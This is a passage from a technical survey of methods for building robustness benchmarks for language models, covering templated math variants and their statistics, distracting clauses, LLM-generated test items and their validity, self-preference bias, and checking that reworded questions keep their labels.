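Scores varied between sets of 100 instances. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B, a small open model, and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names caused less variation than changing the numbers. Most of the 25 models also did worse on the new instances than on the originals, though the difference was small or absent for the strongest ones.

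Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions with extra clauses, and a version in which one added clause does not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

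| Model | Original 100 | New instances | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The scores with two extra clauses are weak evidence about robustness, because those questions need more steps and are harder. The first two columns and the last one are more relevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a sign that models match patterns from their training data and don't reason.

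### Noise and harder arithmetic

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the earlier paper had not compared the score differences it reported with what chance would produce. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on sets of 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The reported spreads of 12 and 15 points are smaller. The variance also grows as accuracy falls towards 50%, which explains why scores varied more on the harder versions.

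They then tested each model's drop separately. At the usual 5% threshold, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new instances and one did significantly better. Even this count may be unreliable, because the paper's results table gives two of these four models, Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, exactly the same averages on the new instances as their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error.

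The new instances also contained larger numbers. In one original question, a child has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template drew the total from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it could not have produced the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with those ranges and 86.6% of the time with smaller ones. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8B, the same change made only a 0.8-point difference.

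In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops aren't significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a model that understands a grade-school question should answer every renamed copy of it correctly, with no chance variation. They also found that Gemma2-9B's written calculations were right 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new instances. On a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points. The model's actual drop was about eight points, so arithmetic slips probably explain only part of it.

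The two sides are partly answering different questions. Ivanova and colleagues show that the average drop is weak evidence of memorisation or poor reasoning. But if a model solves a problem about Sophia and fails the same problem about Claire, it isn't robust to names, whether or not its average score changes. Consistency within each template would measure this directly, unlike the spread in scores between sets of 100 problems.

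A non-significant result also doesn't rule out a drop. With only 100 original questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points, and generating more variants doesn't shrink it. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) applied a better method to 20 of the open models, using a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty and so compares variants with originals from the same template. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant change. The numbers in the variants were indeed larger overall, and after adjusting for their size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

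Długosz and colleagues then asked the eight models to write a short Python function, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Large numbers then no longer made a significant difference. A benchmark builder who wants to test reasoning can use the same method or keep the numbers small. But the drop also depended on the prompt. For five of the eight models, it was no longer significant under any of the four alternative formats, including one that did little more than reword the worked examples.

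None of those models is recent or has more than 30 billion parameters. In newer work, Enevoldsen and colleagues repaired the templates, had native speakers translate them into 14 other languages, and tested open models, including reasoning models such as Qwen 3.5. Across 705 model-language pairs, accuracy was 3.14 points lower on new instances than on the originals. Stronger models did not have smaller drops. The drop was 1.7 points in English (95% interval −0.6 to 4.0) and 5.5 points in Russian. Changing names and numbers therefore does seem to lower accuracy, but by a few points at most in English, and larger numbers in the new instances may still account for some of the drop.

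### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

The statistical objection doesn't apply to the results on items with an irrelevant clause, because Ivanova and colleagues ran the same tests on those results and found a significant drop for all 25 models. A stronger objection is that some of the clauses may have been relevant.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeats the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where Mirzadeh and most of the team worked, had not released the questions with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. On all 945, scores fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each added clause was irrelevant, and only 117 questions passed. On those, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

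One rejected clause, "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", was added to a question that already gave a price, which left some doubt about which price applied. A clause that passed said that Luis had taken three unpaid days off in February, when the question was about a later month. In a customer's message, "My sister returned hers last week" has no bearing on the returns policy, but "the tag said special offer" might make the jacket a sale item.

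GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the experiment used the version that was current when the original paper came out. Its score recovered when the clauses changed, so better models can't explain the recovery. The study was small and informal, though. Its 117 questions may be too few to detect a drop of a few points, and the filter may have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore. The judges also disagreed a lot: Claude Opus 4.6 would have kept 36% of the clauses and GPT-5.5 only 12%, although the drop in score was not significant with either selection. Without Apple's own clauses, nobody can say how many of them were ambiguous. Even so, the original result is no longer good evidence that models can't ignore irrelevant information, especially current models.

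A builder who adds distracting clauses should have people solve the questions with and without them, to check whether readers take the clauses for part of the question. No reader would do that with the meaningless pseudo-words that Zhang and colleagues put before their questions, but pseudo-words are also much less like what a user would write.

### Scoring several instances together

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turns three sets of American competition problems into templates. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||*x*| − 1| + ||*y*| − 1| ≤ 1. The template replaces each 1 with a variable *a*, and a person works out the answer as a function of *a*. Each template produces up to five variants. The strict score is worst-case accuracy, which counts a problem as correct only if the model gets every variant right. The loose score is the average accuracy over variants.

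| Model | Original problems (AMC23) | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 36.9% | 22.7% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9% | 72.0% | 57.0% |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 78.6% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.8% |

Yao and colleagues report average relative drops of 47.9% to 72.9% on the three sets, using the strict score. That score measures worst-case accuracy, which would drop even for a model that had never seen the original problems, so the loose score is the fair comparison. On the loose score, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and Light-R1-7B-DS lost two or three points, while Qwen2.5-MATH-7B lost 14, which suggests memorisation more strongly. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved every original problem and still got 96.4% on the strict score.

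### Random and searched instances

A template can generate thousands of instances, so the builder must choose which ones to use. Mondorf and colleagues argue that random samples can overstate robustness because they miss the instances hardest for a given model. Their method collects a model's correct responses to 200 variants of a template, then measures how far the model's internal activations on a new variant are from those in the correct responses. A large distance predicts a wrong answer fairly well. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM-Symbolic, a wrong response had a larger distance than a right one about 80% of the time.

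A search procedure then changes the value in one gap of the template at a time and keeps the values that increase the distance. The resulting variants lowered accuracy, relative to the original questions, by up to five times as much as random variants did. The models tested were older open ones with up to 72 billion parameters.

Random sampling gives a fair estimate of average accuracy over the template's instances, but it can overstate robustness if the claim is about how bad the results can get, which the search shows. The searched instances are chosen adversarially, so they would put the model they target at a disadvantage in a ranking, as items written against a live model would.

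### Logic puzzles with adjustable difficulty

Programs can generate reasoning problems that involve no arithmetic. *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* (2025) uses puzzles about relations, such as whether one region lies inside another. If A is inside B and B overlaps C, then A may be inside C, overlap it or lie outside it. The model gets a table of the possible results of combining each pair of relations. Two settings control the number of steps in a chain of relations (*k*) and the number of chains the model must combine to rule out possibilities (*b*).

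OpenAI's o3-mini reached 90% accuracy on a single chain of nine steps but had trouble with as few as two chains. Smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 did worse than chance with two or more. A benchmark that only made the chains longer would not have revealed this weakness. These models date from early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests seven reasoning models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. A program generates logical formulas made of clauses such as "A or not B", and each test item asks whether any choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The program expresses each formula in six wordings. The formula determines the label, so all six wordings share it, and the benchmark can test invariance without anyone having to judge paraphrases.

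A longer formula can be harder because the answer depends on more clauses or because it contains more clauses that don't affect the answer. The generator controls the number of each kind separately. A model can get a deceptively high score by answering "satisfiable" too often, so the model must also give values that satisfy the formula, which a program can check immediately. On the returns template, a model can similarly score too well by answering "no" too often. A builder could fix this by asking which condition rules out the return, since the program already has this information.

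### Limits of templates

The most obvious limit of templates is their repetitive wording. Every customer in the returns template writes the same two sentences, while a real customer might write "got this in the feb sale, too late to send back?" A builder can add more wordings by hand or have a language model write the message from the values, but then someone has to check that the message still fits the label. Random values also produce odd combinations, such as a child with 200 bouncy balls. For this reason, Enevoldsen and colleagues had 24 translators adapt names, currencies and units to each language.

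It is still unclear how well scores on generated items predict performance on real ones. *On Robustness-Accuracy Characterization of Large Language Models using Synthetic Datasets*, presented at a 2023 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposed generating sentence-classification tasks with adjustable properties and reported that results on them correlated highly with performance on real tasks. That result covers only sentence classification, and a correlation across models doesn't show that a model's score will drop by the same amount on real items as on generated ones.

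The number of items also makes scores look more precise than they are. With 100 templates, Enevoldsen and colleagues estimated a standard error of 2.29 points for one model's score in one language. Halving that error would take 400 templates, and generating more items from the same 100 would barely reduce it. A thousand items from the returns template measure performance on one policy very precisely but provide almost no information about performance on other policies. However, even 50 templates ranked the models in nearly the same order as 100.

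Fresh instances protect against a model that has memorised particular answers. (GSM1k tests for such memorisation with newly written questions in the style of GSM8K.) Fresh instances offer less protection against a model that has learned the template. As Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge, a model could still memorise the method for each of their published templates and apply it to any numbers. A developer could deliberately train a model to do this by generating a million examples from the public code. Keeping some templates private would help detect the problem, because a model that had learned only the public ones should do noticeably worse on the private ones, provided the two groups are equally hard.

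## Generating test items with a language model

A language model can write items that a template cannot. It can phrase a customer's message in many more ways, or write a question about a detail of a real returns page that no programmer thought to make a variable. But the labels are no longer guaranteed to be correct, because the model's answers may be wrong. Most of the effort therefore goes into finding and removing bad items.

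### From source passage to accepted item

For a benchmark about exceptions in returns policies, the steps would be as follows:

1. Collect source passages, such as 200 shops' returns pages, and keep the ones that contain an exception.
2. Write a separate prompt for each phenomenon. One prompt requests a question whose answer depends on the exception, and another requests an edit that changes what the exception covers.
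3. Generate several candidates for each page.
4. Filter the candidates, using a separate call to a model for each requirement (for example, "Can a reader answer this from the page alone?").
5. Have people check a random sample of the surviving items against the specification.
6. Have other people answer the items without seeing the labels, and drop the items on which they disagree.

Gill and colleagues recreated parts of CondaQA and DROP with GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model when they began. One of them judged 16 outputs of each promising prompt by hand, then at least 100 outputs of the best prompt, for a total of 421 questions and 926 edits.

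Their first prompts reused the instructions for human crowdworkers, and few of the resulting items were valid. They then wrote new prompts for the model. The CondaQA prompt had the model first find what the passage negates, then reverse it, then consider what follows from the negation, and finally write a question. Even so, only 37.5% of the CondaQA questions and 25% of the DROP questions were valid.

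Filtering helped a great deal. The model wrote eight questions per passage, and the researchers kept the first one that passed every filter. For CondaQA, a question had to be about the negated statement, ask about something the negation implies, have a permitted type of answer, and avoid restating the negation. The last filter was crucial because a question that restates the negation, such as "Since sale items can't go back, can she return her sale jacket?", gives away the answer. For DROP, each item had to be a single question with a valid type of answer, require reasoning over more than one part of the passage, and need no outside knowledge. In the final samples, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid.

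The filters were probably the main limit. If each candidate had an independent 37.5% chance of being valid, a batch of eight would contain at least one valid question 98% of the time (1 − 0.625⁸). Candidates for the same passage tend to share faults, so the true figure is lower, but many of the remaining invalid questions must have passed the filters even though their batch contained a valid one.

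Small checks can also mislead. The final DROP prompt scored 16 out of 16 on a small check, then 88.7% on the larger sample. A prompt with a true rate of 88.7% gets a perfect 16 about 15% of the time, and revising the prompt until it gets a perfect score makes such a lucky result more likely. A technique that improves prompts for one dataset may also fail on another. Listing kinds of reasoning with examples improved the DROP questions, but a similar list made the CondaQA questions much worse.

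The model soon became good at rewording or removing a negation. Changing what a negation covers was harder and took two steps. The model first wrote a question whose answer was the negated thing, then edited the passage to change that answer. For the returns policy, the question would be "What can't customers return?", and the edit would change the answer from "sale items" to "sale items ordered in January". Validity was still only moderate for these scope edits, and it was poor for edits that add a reasoning step to a DROP question. Contrast sets depend on such edits, so people would have to check every one rather than a sample.

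Test sets are noticeably worse when nobody checks the generated items. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an error analysis of Icelandic benchmarks, found clear differences between test sets that people had written or translated and sets that were synthetic or machine-translated, especially where nobody had verified or corrected the output.

### YourBench

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool that automates most of this process. A user supplies documents and gets back questions about them.

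The tool first converts each file to text, with captions for any images, and splits the text into chunks. A new chunk begins where two neighbouring sentences differ enough in meaning, or where the current chunk would get too long. The tool also joins chunks from different parts of a document, so that some questions need information from several places. A model then summarises the whole document, because a chunk such as a table may make little sense on its own.

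Next, several models from different families receive the summary and a chunk. They write questions of various types and difficulties, each with an answer and exact quotations from the chunk to support it. Using several models makes the questions more varied and reduces the influence of any one model's tendencies.

The tool then applies two automatic filters. The first finds the stretch of the source that best matches each quotation and divides twice the length of the match by the combined length of the quotation and that stretch. A perfect quotation scores 1, and the tool keeps a question only if its quotations average more than 0.85. The second filter groups questions that have nearly the same meaning, keeps one from each group, and weights it in proportion to the group's size.

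The quotation filter catches invented evidence but not wrong answers. Suppose a model writes "Can I return a sale jacket after ten days?", answers "yes", and quotes "may be returned within 30 days" from the policy. The quotation matches the policy, so the item passes even if the correct answer is "no". The second filter compares only questions, so it would treat the items in a contrast set, where the question stays the same and only the policy changes, as duplicates and keep just one. Anyone building contrast sets should therefore check for duplicates between whole sets rather than between individual questions.

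To test the tool, Shashidhar and colleagues gathered 7,368 documents published after 1 March 2025, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Twenty annotators rated 2,000 of the generated questions, with three annotators per question, and judged about 85% to be valid, meaning clear, sensible and answerable from the document. The share of valid questions depended on the model that wrote them. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest, at 96%, but its questions were also the least varied, with a diversity score of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5 32B's questions scored 0.93 for diversity, and 81% were valid. DeepSeek V3's scored 0.90, and 90% were valid, so a builder doesn't always have to choose between validity and diversity.

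Those ratings were of the questions, so they don't show how many labels were right. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) built a similar pipeline and reviewed 120 of the items it made from textbooks. In 111, the question was well formed and the answer was correct. The other 7.5% were faulty, and at that rate about 27% of groups of four in a contrast set would contain at least one faulty item.

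### Questions for different users

A language model given the same instructions every time tends to write one kind of question. *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from research papers on COVID-19 and related viruses. Experts had written questions like "What can respiratory viruses cause?", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted this way, produced long, detailed questions, such as one about the main routes of transmission early in the Wuhan outbreak and which was more significant.

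Their tool, DataMorgana, lets the builder describe the expected users and questions in ordinary language. Each description belongs to a category, and the builder sets how common it should be. By default there are five categories:

| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| User's expertise | expert; novice |
| Type of answer | short fact; open-ended |
| Background | none; the user first reveals something about themselves |
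| Phrasing | short or long natural question; short or long search query |
| Vocabulary | close to the document's; different from it |

These give 64 combinations. For each item, the tool picks a document and one option from each category, then puts the descriptions into the prompt. A novice's short search query about the returns policy might be "return sale jacket february", while a long natural question with some background might begin "I bought my son a jacket in your February sale and it's too small".

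With fixed instructions, 92% of the questions about the virus papers contained a four-word sequence that also appeared in another question. DataMorgana reduced this to 37%, but its questions fit the documents somewhat less closely, and the answerability score fell from 0.98 to 0.89 out of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the questions and scored them, so these scores are weaker evidence than human ratings.

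DataMorgana draws a new document and set of options for every item, so if a model does worse on search queries, the documents behind them may just have been harder. For a robustness benchmark, the builder should instead fix the policy, the customer's situation and the label, and generate one message for each style. The differences then come from the style, as long as someone checks that every message still contains the facts that determine the answer. For example, "Return sale jacket february" leaves out the ten days. This doesn't matter under the original policy, which doesn't allow sale items to be returned, but it would change the label if the policy accepted sale items within 30 days.

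### Valid items that are easier

Gill and colleagues then compared their generated items with the human originals. They asked 16 researchers and doctoral students in language technology which item in a randomly ordered pair followed the guidelines better. Participants often preferred the generated items, but by small margins. Of 31 pairs of CondaQA paraphrase edits, they preferred the generated edit in 10 and the human one in 6, and judged the rest equally good or bad. For questions, they preferred the generated version 11 to 10. For DROP edits that add a reasoning step, they preferred the human version 11 to 6. The generated items did much better when the comparison included only those that both the participant and an author considered valid, but this removes the worst generated items and keeps the worst human ones.

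The participants judged only 58.1% of the human-written CondaQA questions valid, compared with 64.5% of those generated by GPT-4-Turbo. An author had judged 77.4% of the same generated questions valid. A validity rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the same judges also rate human-written items. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were rated higher because they were simpler and followed the definitions more closely, while human writers interpreted the guidelines more freely.

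But simplicity is a drawback in a test. To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues took generated items that an author had judged valid and collected three answers to each from crowdworkers. They kept the items on which at least two workers agreed, then ran five models on the generated and human versions. DROP scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the label.

| Model | CondaQA accuracy, human → generated | CondaQA whole-group consistency, human → generated | DROP F1, human → generated |
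|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

Every model had higher accuracy and F1 on the generated items. Consistency rose for three models, barely changed for Qwen and fell by about 15 points for Llama, which Gill and colleagues treat as the exception.

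The DROP gap is probably smaller than it looks. The human sample contained only questions that experts had extended with an extra reasoning step, and these were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the ordinary DROP test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. For o3-mini, the gap shrinks from 16.6 points to 6.6 when the generated questions are compared with all the original questions behind the DROP contrast set. GPT-4-Turbo's questions may have been about as hard as typical DROP questions, at least for GPT-4o. The CondaQA comparison is cleaner because o3-mini and Llama scored about the same on the human sample as on the full development set.

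Model rankings on CondaQA also changed. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy on the human items and the highest on the generated ones, while Llama went from first to last in whole-group consistency. Some of this may be chance, because the generated set contained only 44 complete groups. A consistency score on that set has a standard error of seven or eight points, and Llama's fall is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference.

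Gill and colleagues conclude that builders should not yet rely on language models to write new benchmarks, especially if validity is the only check on quality. Their evidence comes from two reading tests, small samples and one generator from 2024, and they acknowledge that the step-by-step prompts that made the items valid may also have made them easier. Still, easy items are a serious concern for robustness benchmarks. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* found that right-to-wrong flips are most common where a model is least sure of its answer, so a benchmark of easy items will tend to make models look more robust than they are.

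The objection is weaker for simpler purposes. Gill and colleagues recommend generated items for large numbers of inexpensive, basic tests like those in CheckList, and human-written items for unusual cases and complicated situations.

### Agreement with existing benchmarks

Other researchers report that generated benchmarks rank models much as human-made ones do. They generally measure this with Pearson correlation, which shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which shows how similar two rankings are. Both reach 1 for perfect agreement.

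Shashidhar and colleagues used a few Wikipedia pages per subject to generate new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The model calls cost less than $15 in total. They then ran eight models on both versions and reported a Spearman correlation of 1.00 between the models' average scores. The averages printed in the paper don't match its own subject scores and would give a slightly different order. Averages recalculated from the subject scores do agree perfectly in rank:

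| Model | Original subjects | Generated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84.8% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen1 72B | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0% | 66.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen1 7B | 62.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.0% | 42.8% |

The second, third and fourth models are 5.8 points apart on the original subjects but only 0.6 on the generated ones. Each model's average on the generated subjects has a standard error of about one point, so another batch of questions could easily have put those three in a different order.

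A high correlation is easy to get when the models differ widely in strength. The original averages in the table have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If a generated test measured the same ability, but with a random error of standard deviation 4 points for each model, the expected Pearson correlation would be about 11/√(11² + 4²) = 0.94. If the same test compared models with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation would be about 2/√(2² + 4²) = 0.45. The test would almost never reverse the order of two models 20 points apart, but it would reverse the order of two models one point apart about 43% of the time. Someone choosing between this year's leading models is usually comparing models that are close together.

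Averages also hide how much the original and generated results differ by subject. Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the Spearman correlation between original and generated scores was only 0.30 and the Pearson correlation 0.38. Llama 3 70B scored 92.0% in social science and 80.0% in anatomy on the original questions, but 50.5% and 78.8% on the generated ones. In anatomy and virology, the generated questions were easier for seven of the eight models, although Shashidhar and colleagues describe them as consistently harder. In social science, seven models that had scored between 80% and 92% on the original questions all scored between 46% and 52% on the generated ones. When models of such different sizes score about the same, faulty questions are at least as likely an explanation as difficult ones.

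Majurski and Matuszek ran a larger comparison, with 13 models and passages from 12 existing question sets. Several models generated new questions from the same passages, and a combined set included questions from five of these models. The Spearman column below compares the 13 models' rankings, and the Pearson column compares scores for each combination of model and question set.

| Generator | Pearson, multiple choice | Spearman, multiple choice | Pearson, open-ended | Spearman, open-ended |
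|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

A ranking agreement of 0.91 still allows for noticeable changes. With 13 models, swapping two models four places apart and one neighbouring pair gives this value. Agreement was much weaker for open-ended questions, which have no answer options.

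General ability did not reliably predict which model wrote the best test. GPT-4.1 did worse than the much smaller Gemma 3 27B on all four measures, and GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model got nearly all of them right. Majurski and Matuszek connect this with question length, because some generators included so much detail that it helped the model to answer. In CondaQA, however, the human questions were both longer than the generated ones, averaging 27 words against 18, and harder. Length alone is therefore an unreliable sign of difficulty, and a builder needs to check whether the extra words add conditions or hints.

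Llama 4 Maverick had rewritten most of the original human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage, and had supplied wrong options for the multiple-choice version. This may have made the two sets more alike, although Majurski and Matuszek tried two other models for the rewriting and found little difference. They also recreated six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from open textbooks, and got a Pearson correlation of 0.78 and a Spearman correlation of 0.83. Even so, they say the method is not yet suitable for testing the most capable models.

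These results don't really contradict Gill and colleagues. A generated test can separate weak models from strong ones while being easier overall, because a uniform rise in scores doesn't change the correlation. The two agreement studies also covered mostly factual questions, not minimally edited groups. Neither measured whether a model loses as much accuracy on generated items as on human-written ones when the wording changes, which a robustness benchmark would need.

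### Models that take their own tests

A model may have an advantage on items it wrote. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) examined translation tests in which one model both writes the source texts and scores the translations. Every model came first on its own test but ranked lower on the other models' tests. Writing the texts and scoring the translations each contributed to the bias, and doing both made it worse. A likely cause is that each model wrote repetitive texts in its own style, even when instructed to vary them, and these were easier for it to translate. *Silencer* (2025) found a similar bias in mathematics and language-understanding tests and traced it to several causes.

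Builders can estimate how much advantage a model gets on items it wrote by having two models each write a test and take both tests. Suppose model A scores 90% on its own test and 80% on B's, while model B scores 82% on A's test and 84% on its own. A is 8 points ahead on its own test and 4 behind on B's. If both models get the same advantage on their own items, A's true lead is the average of 8 and −4, or 2 points, and the advantage is half the difference between them, or 6 points.

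Not every generated benchmark shows this effect. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the items for Gill and colleagues, but its accuracy on CondaQA rose by only 3 points, less than that of three of the other four models. Mixing items from several generators reduces the risk without removing it, since each model still meets some of its own work. It is safer to leave out a model's own items when calculating its score, and to use a different model, or an exact match with the label, for grading. (Otmakhova and colleagues tested for a related circularity in *FLUKE*, where a language model edited existing items.)

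Machine-written text may also be easier for language models in general, in which case changing the generator won't help. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that language models were substantially better at grading synthetic math solutions than real students' reasoning, which they struggled to grade. Grading is a different task from answering questions, but the result is a good reason to include some human-written items in any generated benchmark as a check.

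### Stronger generators

GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old, and current models would probably produce more valid items with fewer filters. It is less clear whether those items would be harder. *CHIMERA* (2026) had two judges compare problems generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set written by experts. On average, both judges ranked the generated problems higher for clarity, soundness and depth of reasoning. But the judges were language models, and the generated problems were meant for training. Gill and colleagues' human participants also preferred generated items that turned out to be easier.

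Asking the generator for harder items may not solve the problem, because language models judge difficulty poorly. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o to write 385 hard programming problems, and it then labelled 384 of them as medium. It had labelled most real hard problems as easy. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate how hard questions from a large reading and writing test were for students, and a much older kind of language model, trained for the task, predicted difficulty better than any of the large models.

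A builder therefore has to measure difficulty by having people and models answer the items. Gill and colleagues point out that revising the prompts until scores fall to the level of a human-written set would take a lot of work, because each revision would require new validity checks and new answers. It would also bring back the drawbacks of writing against a live model.

Repeating their comparison with a current generator would be more affordable. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in consistency, the usual standard, would require about 390 groups of each version instead of their 44. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for 1,242 answers, or about $4.20 for three answers to one item. At that rate, 390 generated groups of four items would cost roughly $6,600, not counting replacements for items on which people disagree.

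## Rewording existing test questions

Unlike a newly generated question, an existing one comes with a label that people have checked and a difficulty known from earlier results. The risk is that rewording the question can make the label wrong.

### From seed item to scored pair

The procedure has six steps:

1. Select seed items and recheck their labels, since every variant inherits an error. Items of middling difficulty are the most useful, because an item that a model already fails has no right answer to lose.
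2. Choose families of change. The usual ones are characters (typos), words (synonyms, dropped words), syntax (passive to active), full paraphrase, formatting (spaces, capitals, line breaks) and added irrelevant text.
3. Set the strength, such as the share of words that get a typo.
4. Generate the variants, store the settings, and give every model the same ones.
5. Confirm that the old label is still correct for each variant, and relabel or drop the rest.
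6. Run the model on the seed item and the variant, and score them as a pair, with consistency or the two flip rates.

The examples below apply three of the families to the returns question. The customer writes "I ordered a sale jacket in February, ten days ago. Can I return it?", and the label is "no".

| Family | Changed text | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Characters (message) | I orderd a sale jaket in Febuary, ten days ago. Can I retrun it? | no |
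| Syntax (policy) | Customers may return orders placed before 1 March within 30 days, except sale items | no |
| Careful paraphrase (policy) | You have 30 days to send back anything you ordered before 1 March, unless it was in the sale | no |
| Careless paraphrase (policy) | You have 30 days to send back anything you ordered before 1 March | yes |

The careless paraphrase reads well and keeps both the date and the time limit, so a hurried reviewer could approve it. But it drops the exception, which changes the correct answer to "yes". If the label stays at "no", a model loses the point for reading the new text correctly and would get it by always answering "no". If 5% of variants had this fault, a perfect model would still drop five points, which is at least as large as many of the drops that researchers report.

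### Checking that the label survives

Benchmark builders can't assume that a reworded question is still valid. The best-known evidence comes from AdvGLUE, an adversarial benchmark from 2021. Around 90% of the items that automatic attack methods produced for it either changed the meaning of the original or misled human annotators too. These methods look for rewordings that change a model's answer, and one easy way to do that is to change the correct answer. The 90% figure therefore doesn't apply to random typos or to paraphrases that weren't selected for causing failures.

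Otmakhova and colleagues used thorough human review in *FLUKE*. GPT-4o made the edits, and a program discarded those that changed more text than expected. In the first stage of review, four annotators per item judged whether the edit followed the instructions and the text still read fluently. The pass rate ranged from 50% for replacing a simple word with one that has a prefix or suffix to 93% for making the style casual. In the second stage, annotators answered the edited item without seeing the original label, and the team rejected items for which they chose an option such as "Not sure".

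The second stage also identified edits that changed the correct answer. Adding a negation changed the label on 53% of film-review items, and swapping two people's roles in a sentence changed it on 82% of items where the task is to identify the person a pronoun refers to. Those items stayed in the benchmark with new labels. For four tasks with about 1,700 finished items each, the review cost €7,233, or roughly €1 per item.

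Having a reviewer answer the reworded question is probably a better check than having them compare it with the original. If a paraphrase drops the phrase "except sale items", a reviewer who has just read the original may not notice, but someone who sees only the paraphrase will answer "yes" and reveal the error.

Using a model to check reworded questions is cheaper than using human reviewers. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) used one to check the four word-level changes they considered riskiest: typos, merged words, split words and dropped stop words (small words such as "of" and "to"). Three experts first reviewed 35 pairs of original and changed questions for each combination of benchmark and change, to judge whether the change had removed or altered information that the original answer depends on. GPT-5 then applied the same test to 100 pairs per combination, 2,400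 in all, and flagged five. In one kind of failure, the change broke up a phrase such as "greater than".

That is a pass rate of 99.8%, but the experts seem to have been stricter. They agreed with one another on 89% of their pairs, so at least one expert must have flagged a fault in each of the other 11%. GPT-5 agreed with the experts on 94%. If it flagged faults in their pairs as rarely as in its own, the experts must have found faults in about 6%. The true fault rate could therefore be well above 0.2%, and a rate of 6% would explain a good part of the drops that these changes caused.

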